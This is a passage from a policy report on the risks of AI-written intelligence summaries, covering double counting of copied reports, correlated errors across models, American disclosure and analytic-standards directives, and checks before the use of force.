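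Context may distort the numbers further. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem's group, in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it qualified a statement they already treated as true. People did this too, but much less. So a model that associates a country with aggression may interpret "a possible attack" by that country as more probable than the analyst meant.

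Separate fields work badly when a summary merges two judgments with different confidence levels. In that case, the tool should print both levels, though this takes more space. A dissent also needs its reason, because a minister can't weigh "the navy disagrees" without one. No published test seems to measure how often these tools preserve dissents.

### Dates and superseded files

Ordinary retrieval has trouble telling an old version of a document from a new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a limit from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit matches both versions almost equally well. The paper cites a system called VersionRAG, which records changes between document versions and answered 90 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary retrieval.

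Simply favouring newer files helps less. Ahmed and colleagues found that it cut errors from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and only when the dates were accurate. A recent summary can repeat an old assessment, so the tool should record the date of the evidence as well as the date the file was saved.

Version records would not have caught the pipeline report in the strait example, because it was not a new version of the naval assessment.

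Marking an old assessment as superseded is also better than removing it, because the newer one may be worse. If the American agencies had deleted each estimate on Iraq when they replaced it, nobody in October 2002 could have seen that the 1999 estimate was more cautious.

### Tracing reports to a common origin

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured double counting directly. They showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the models had nothing but the reports to go on. Some prompts contained one report, others three identical copies from different outlets, and others the copies plus a note that all three reprinted one wire story. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted:

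| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models did not follow the note at all, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it completely. Without the note, Gemini too wrongly accepted most claims based on a single report.

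A more dependable method is to group the copies and show the model one report from each group. In a test with claims planted in 15,084 real news articles, this cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from around 60 per cent to 9 per cent. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama.

The grouping software, which looked for similar text, linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of 600 rewrites by language models. This is a serious weakness because an AI summary is a rewrite. A second method, which looks for names that the earlier report lacked, caught most of the AI rewrites but only 17 per cent of ordinary news stories derived from a shared source.

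An easier option than detection is for an agency to attach an identifier for the original source when a tool first makes a summary, and keep it on every later version. The identifier could be a meaningless number, so two agencies could discover they rely on the same source without learning who it is. This might have exposed how much of the case for Iraq's mobile weapons plants depended on Curveball.

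The model still has to use the information properly. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much credit to several reports of one medical trial, and that recognizing the shared origin did not solve the problem. An instruction to discount copies can also weaken evidence that isn't a copy, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). Labels can also be forged, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed the weight models gave to evidence even when nothing authenticated it.

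Keeping only one report per source loses detail when an agent says different things in March and May. Medical reviewers avoid this by linking all the reports of a study, counting the study once, and keeping whatever is useful from each report.

### Declining when the sources are thin

A tool could also decline to draw a conclusion from weak evidence. Metales and colleagues tried this by letting models answer "Unsure", which was the right answer for claims about people who don't exist. Given one report, phi4 answered "Unsure" for 68 per cent of the false claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 89 per cent. With three copies of the report, the figures fell to 4 and 41 per cent. With three differently worded reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim. A tool that can't recognize when reports share an origin will stop answering "Unsure" when repetition makes a weak claim look strong.

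When evidence about an adversary's intentions is thin, it makes more sense for the tool to pass on what was reported without inferring a motive than to decline to answer. The earlier example, "Its reason is unknown," does this. Such evidence is nearly always thin, so a tool that declined every time would soon lose its users, and one that withheld a lone agent's warning of an attack would be dangerous.

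### Asking several models

A second model can catch the first one's errors only if it makes different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one short text relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. An automatic support check depends on much the same judgment. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

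> effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

Studies of other tasks have found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a bank of AI judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges would. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all failed on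 the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. The evidence most relevant to crises comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, in which three older models forecast world events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula. If two checkers each wrongly accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share that both accept is:

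> *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two checkers each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 per cent of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to 3.7 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces joint acceptance to 2.8 per cent, but halving each checker's error rate with the correlation still at 0.3 reduces it to 1.7 per cent. In one test on open models, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, yet joint acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the models, the same pairing raised joint acceptance slightly.

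Better models may not solve this either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors.

Agreement between models is still some evidence that they are right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of models was unanimous and wrong on only 2 to 3 per cent of 198 hard science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement was a positive but weak sign of correctness, and was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models. An agency could reasonably treat disagreement between models as a reason to open the source report, but it should not describe agreement as confirmation, particularly about a famous rival, because the models were all trained on the same articles about it.

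### The Air Force's question

The Air Force unit that asked how to verify that a model complies with American analytic standards was worried because identical inputs can produce different outputs and a model may invent sources. In its note on Air University's website, the unit writes that a human analyst who behaved this way "would not be trusted at best".

Air University has since made the question part of a broader one, *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, and lists two student papers from 2025 under it. In one, Andrew Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT's answers matched those of a human research team in 60 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek's in 53 per cent. This is relevant to judging intentions, though the human team could be wrong too. In the other, Jonathan Nicholson recommends retrieval to keep models up to date. Going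 by the university's descriptions, neither paper scores AI summaries against the standards.

In 2024, McMahon proposed an experiment on two of the standards: separating evidence from judgment and considering alternatives. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* covers no work that shows a model fully meeting a standard of traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreement and human review.

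### A test of implied intentions

None of these studies measures what a summary leads its reader to believe about a rival's plans. A test could do so with sets of mock reports that are identical except for one feature:

| Feature | Two versions of a report | What a faithful summary should do |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The same troop movement by China and by an invented state | Imply the same intentions |
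| Date | Satellite images from last week and from last year | Give the date, and not present the old sighting as current |
| Evidence | Hearsay from a driver and a plan from a well-placed official | Imply a higher chance of an attack in the second version |

People who have not seen the report would read each summary, with the country's name hidden, and estimate the chance that the rival plans to attack within a month. Another group would do the same with the full report. Comparing the two groups' estimates would show how much the summary changes readers' judgment, and whether the change is larger for some versions than for others.

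All three comparisons are necessary. Suppose readers of the full reports put the chance of attack at 30 per cent when the evidence is hearsay and 60 per cent when it is the official's plan, while readers of the summaries put it at 55 and 60. The tool has removed most of the effect that the strength of the evidence had on readers' estimates. If it did so equally for every country, it would still pass a test that checked only for country bias.

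Existing methods could do part of the scoring. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist on whether a summary drops hedges, turns a hypothesis into a fact, or attributes a claim to the wrong source. Belem and colleagues' pairwise comparison could measure changes in certainty, though they validated it only for texts that make the same underlying claim. Gorbett and colleagues pair opposite statements, such as "larger than" and "smaller than". Researchers could similarly ask a checking model whether a summary supports "the rival plans to attack" and, separately, whether it supports "the rival does not plan to attack". If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer must be wrong, and researchers can detect this without an answer key. The test would miss a model that confidently picks the wrong statement.

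The test would have to be fairly large. If readers' estimates typically vary by 20 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two versions takes about 250 independent estimates of each. The researchers should use many reports, because 250 people's estimates from one summary would be weak evidence about the tool overall. They should run each report through the tool several times, to separate the effect of a country's name from ordinary variation between runs, and include human editors for comparison.

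## What can agencies and governments require?

An agency can build all of these checks into its summary tool and still leave people free to skip them, whereas a rule makes someone responsible for running them. The United States already has detailed rules for written intelligence, and most of the damaging changes an AI summary can make would break at least one of them. It is less clear whether those rules, written for analysts' finished papers, cover a chatbot's three-line summary, or whether anyone enforces them before a leader acts.

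### Standards written for analysts

The American standards date from the years of the Iraq failure. A reform law of 2004 required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. As McMahon recounts in his Belfer Center (2024) paper, this led to Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards for how analysts reason and write, and several of them address errors that AI summaries make:

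- Analysts must separate what the intelligence says from their own assumptions and judgments. A summary that adds "to gain leverage" or "aggressive" without support breaks this rule.
- They must assess plausible alternative explanations, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. Dropping the navy's dissent from the troop report would break this one.
- They must describe what affects a source's credibility, including its access, its motives and whether its information is still current.
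- They must explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones.

The directive also states that the message a reader receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send", which is close to a definition of faithfulness.

The rule on earlier judgments requires daily crisis reports to mention changes in a judgment, but not to confirm that an unchanged judgment still holds. If Tuesday's report doesn't mention the chance of a blockade, a reader can't tell whether analysts reassessed it or left Monday's judgment in place. A model that summarizes a week of such reports could present Monday's judgment as the current view.

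Under Directive 206, which covers sourcing, analysts use standard descriptions to tell readers how good each source is. ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. Federal News Network reported that ODNI updated a companion standard in December 2024 on citing public and commercial information, including services powered by AI. According to Pangea Research, the update set the first citation requirements for generative AI. A sample citation from Babel Street, a company that sells tools for searching public data, names the platform and quotes the whole prompt. If analysts followed that example, readers could see when a prompt contained a leading question.

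Both directives are on ODNI's own list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, and the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI mentions neither. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for analysts, issues a counterpart called the Common Analytical Standards. One of their principles is comprehensive coverage of the available information.

These rules have two weaknesses in dealing with AI. First, they apply to analytic products, so when a minister's aide pastes a finished assessment into a chat tool, the output may reach the minister without any reviewer having checked it against the standards. Second, agencies enforce the rules largely by grading samples of finished work afterwards, which can reveal that a tool repeatedly leaves out dissenting views but won't stop a faulty report from going out.

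A faulty report can also stay in use after it has been corrected. ODNI has had a policy on revised and recalled intelligence products since 2020. When a model has summarized a report in other documents, a recall has to reach those documents too, which is possible only if each summary lists its sources.

### The duty to tell readers about AI

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains the most direct American rule on AI-written intelligence. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies may withhold the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. Staff remain accountable for analysis they base on AI and must be able to challenge or reject what it produces. Agencies must also design their AI so analysts can comply with Directives 203 and 206.

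That rule seems to address the problem with the Chinese ship report, but it may not have applied, because Directive 505 binds the intelligence agencies and the analyst worked for a military command. The directive also exempts free, unmodified public chatbots if the use is otherwise lawful. Even if the analyst used one, the exemption is unlikely to have covered giving it secret intercepts.

The directive's present status is uncertain too. It was written to carry out National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI. On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced that policy with NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". The duty to notify readers has probably survived, because that phrase most naturally refers to a framework issued alongside the Biden memorandum,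 and because Directive 505 also rests on statutes, which a president cannot rescind. But the new memorandum requires agencies to bring all their AI policies into line with it, and an official who found the notices inconvenient could argue that the duty had lapsed. ODNI could settle the question by adding a sentence to its next directive saying whether the duty still applies.

### Faster adoption

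American policy in 2026 has mainly been about speed. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced organizational changes to spread AI through the armed forces faster, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In March, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) described similar work for the intelligence agencies. In June, the Pentagon revised its principles for selecting targets so that AI could start an action with a person monitoring it, where previously the person had started it.

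NSPM-11 orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing the AI. CNN's story about the ship appeared between the two deadlines.

Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum is a move toward caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to adoption first, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious government. Both can be right, because the memorandum is less cautious than Biden's policy but more cautious than Trump's initial hands-off approach to AI companies.

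The memorandum's most useful clause for summaries may be the one that bars companies from materially modifying an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a supplier could change a model overnight, earlier tests of how well it preserves dissents would reveal little about its current summaries. But the memorandum doesn't mention analytic standards, citations or notices to readers. It defines reliability as performing "as required", so it covers the faithfulness of summaries only if someone requires it.

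Congress has mostly told the agencies to write their own rules. A statute summarized by PolicyRisk gave the intelligence director until December 2024 to set policies on buying, building and using AI, with a review at least once a year. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings after Trump signed NSPM-11. Three other Democratic senators later asked for the inquiry into the ship incident. Hearings and inquiries could uncover how the false report got through, but they would not require analysts to label such reports in the future.

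### What to disclose, and to whom

Debora Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, has proposed five changes for the American agencies:

1. Mark which parts of an analysis came from AI, and describe the prompts.
2. Require ways for people to dissent and consider alternatives, such as devil's advocates and structured techniques.
3. Use several models together with human judgment, so that analysts do not all converge on one answer.
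4. Train analysts to recognize invented content, bias and overconfidence.
5. Keep logs, validate results, and investigate afterwards when a judgment derived from AI proves wrong.

Her first and fifth proposals would work well together, since an inquiry into a case like the Chinese ship needs both the prompts and the logs. Kohli and others found that different models often make the same mistakes, so her third proposal is weaker than it sounds and depends on the human judgment she includes.

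*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines disclosure from the perspective of the decision-makers who read intelligence. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, commissioned the seven-month study. The researchers interviewed officials, held focus groups and ran a simulated decision with senior officials. Decision-makers had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to work out causes. They were also more willing to trust AI-derived intelligence when non-AI sources supported it.

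Both instincts are sensible, but neither would have protected much against the ship report. The chatbot made a mistake in identification, a kind of task for which officials trust AI more. The report could also already seem to have support from other sources.

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment should set standard wording for AI's limitations and a threshold for telling readers that AI was involved. Assessments should stay readable for people without technical training, with details of the AI system's performance available on request. Britain's academy for intelligence assessment should work out what training analysts need. Decision-makers and their staff should get basic training in AI, and optional short briefings from experts just before high-stakes decisions. A formal programme should accredit the AI systems that analysts use.

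The threshold for applying a label is the most important of these, because readers learn almost nothing from a label that appears on everything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 per cent of reports contain a serious error. If AI helps with all of the faulty reports and 95 per cent of the sound ones, a report labelled "AI-assisted" has a 5.2 per cent chance of containing a serious error, barely more than the average report. If the label instead appears only when a model has drawn a conclusion that no source states, and this happens in 60 per cent of the faulty reports and 10 per cent of the sound ones, a labelled report has a 24 per cent chance of containing a serious error, which is a good reason to check the sources. The CIA plans to put AI on all its analytic platforms, so a label reading "AI-assisted" may soon be nearly universal.

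The training that Hughes and colleagues propose is meant to build decision-makers' trust in assessments that draw on AI, but trusting every such assessment more would not protect leaders from faulty ones. Trainers could instead measure whether leaders learn to accept sound summaries and question faulty ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, proposes requiring explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He worries most about indirect use, in which an AI summary written for some ordinary purpose can feed into a broader assessment and then into nuclear planning, when nobody may know that AI was involved. Every later document that uses the claim therefore has to repeat the disclosure. Shanahan adds that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask whether AI was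 involved.

Martin's description of intelligence as delegation suggests a limit on how analysts use AI. An analyst who gives part of his work to a model is passing on work that a policymaker delegated to him, and she won't know unless he tells her. Unlike her, he can usually read the sources, so a reasonable rule would let him delegate the sorting and the first draft but require him to do the final check of the text against its sources himself.

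### Do the older remedies work?

Pfaff's second proposal relies on structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures that make analysts lay out their reasoning. Agencies adopted them long before AI, partly in response to failures like the one over Iraq. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer devised at the CIA. An analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the strait dispute, two fuel ships fit both an exercise and a blockade, so the grid would show that the ships do little to help the analyst choose between those explanations.

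The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Experiments offer little evidence that it does so. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the method. Those trained in it did not follow all the steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith also tested it on an intelligence scenario and found no significant reduction in confirmation bias or in the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

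A sample of 50 could easily miss a modest benefit, and an exercise cannot reproduce months of work on one country. Still, an agency that requires the technique should not assume that the requirement has dealt with bias. The grid also has a weakness that AI would make worse. If a model enters three summaries of one intercept as three rows, the analyst counts the same evidence three times. A model can fill in the grid within minutes, but if it works from a summary that omits a dissent, the grid will omit the dissent too.

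A grid can still be worth keeping as a record, because a colleague who disagrees can point to the row where the reasoning went wrong. That is harder to do with a page of fluent prose.

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not he believes what he says. Israeli military intelligence set up an office to do this after the 1973 war, but Hamas still took Israel by surprise in October 2023. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups thought of more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone had been told to play the part. An agency might therefore gain more by protecting analysts who already disagree than by appointing someone to disagree.

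A model can argue against a report with less effort than a person can, but it can object to anything, so its objections are not evidence that the report is wrong. It would be more useful to give the model a narrower task, which is to name the one claim that would reverse the conclusion if it were false and quote the evidence for it. Directive 203 already requires analysts to state the assumptions on which an argument depends. For the Chinese ship, that claim would have been what the ship was carrying, and someone could then have checked the cargo list.

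### Checks before the use of force

A government could require someone other than the writer to read the original intelligence before forces move and sign a statement that the sources support the claim on which the operation depends. The rule should apply when commanders start planning, because in the ship incident the closer look came only after planes were in the air. Agencies would have to arrange the reader's security clearance, and perhaps a translator, in advance.

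The reader can confirm only that the report matches its source. To find out whether the source is right, officials need a second, independent source. If an intercept describes a cargo, the second source might be an agent in the port of departure or the supplier's records. Another summary of the intercept or a second model's opinion of it would not be independent, because both rely on the intercept.

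Direct contact with the rival can test a judgment about its intentions, which neither of the other checks can do well. The rival may lie, but it may also give an explanation that analysts had not considered, or agree to an inspection, as China did with the Yinhe in 1993. Contact also takes preparation. During the Cuban missile crisis, one long message from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to receive and decode, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. Even when a line exists, the rival may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

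The following table compares the main safeguards. Except for review, the times are rough estimates because few measurements exist. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* notes that an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds, then wait hours or days for coordination, source validation and approval.

| Safeguard | Likely time | Would it have caught the ship error? |
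|---|---|---|
| Full review under Directives 203 and 206 | Hours to days | Probably, if a reviewer compared the report with the cargo list |
| Label showing what AI did | Seconds, if the tool adds it | Not by itself, but it would have given officers a reason to look sooner |
| Prompts attached to the report | Seconds to attach, minutes to read | Only if the fault lay in the question |
| Expert briefing for decision-makers | About half an hour | Unlikely, unless it led someone to ask for the source |
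| Accreditation of the AI system | Months, before any crisis | Unlikely, since an accredited system can still make a mistake |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Several hours by hand | Probably not, because the false identification would have gone into the grid as evidence |
| Devil's advocate | An hour or two, or minutes with AI | Possibly, if the advocate asked how anyone knew what the cargo was |
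| A person reads the original | Minutes to a few hours | Very probably, since a closer look did expose it |
| Second independent source | Hours to days | Yes, if it identified the cargo |
| Contact with China | Hours to weeks | Only if it led to an inspection |

Whether a check is worth the wait depends on what the delay puts at risk. Let *q* be the chance that the report is false, *d* the chance that the check would reveal this, and *H* the harm of acting on a false report. Let *m* be the chance that waiting loses the opportunity to act, and *L* the harm of losing it if the report is true. The government should wait when:

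> *q* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *m* × *L*

Suppose a government is deciding whether to board a ship, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a report about its cargo is false. If a check would find the error 60 per cent of the time, and a needless boarding does 50 units of harm, the check prevents 9 units of harm on average. Suppose also that a day's delay has a 10 per cent chance of letting the ship escape, which would do 40 units of harm if the report is true. Waiting then does 2.8 units of harm on average, so the government should wait for the check. A merchant ship travelling at 14 knots covers only about 620 kilometres a day, so there will often be time to do this.

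If the report instead warns of a missile attack within minutes, the delay might have a 90 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 units. The expected loss from waiting would then be 63, far more than the check could prevent. Requiring forces always to wait for a second source would therefore be reckless. A government could require the check for boardings, raids and planned strikes, but exempt immediate self-defence.

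### The case against waiting

Officials argue that slow adoption is dangerous too. Ratcliffe said in June that the CIA had often taken three years or more to acquire a new technology and approve its security, by which time the technology was out of date. He refuses to "make perfect the enemy of good", and expects the country that uses technology best to determine the world's future. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) claims that Biden's policy burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. NSPM-11 adds that America's competitors are developing military and intelligence AI with little regard for human oversight.

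In a foreword to the study by Hughes and colleagues, the head of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which approves Britain's main assessments, warned that without AI "we risk drowning in data" and missing new dangers. Hughes and colleagues argue that an agency that chooses not to use AI may breach the principle of comprehensive coverage, because it leaves material unread that a machine could have searched.

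That is a strong argument for using AI to find evidence, such as the satellite pictures of India's test site that went unexamined in 1998. It gives less support to letting AI write the final version a leader reads, which saves an editor's time but adds no evidence. The need to buy tools quickly, on a timescale Ratcliffe measures in months, also doesn't conflict with spending an hour examining the source before boarding a ship.

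Agencies could use some of the time AI saves to check its summaries. Hughes and colleagues cite an American estimate that AI could save an intelligence analyst more than 45 working days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. A tenth of that would give each analyst about 36 hours a year, enough for 72 half-hour comparisons between a summary and its sources.
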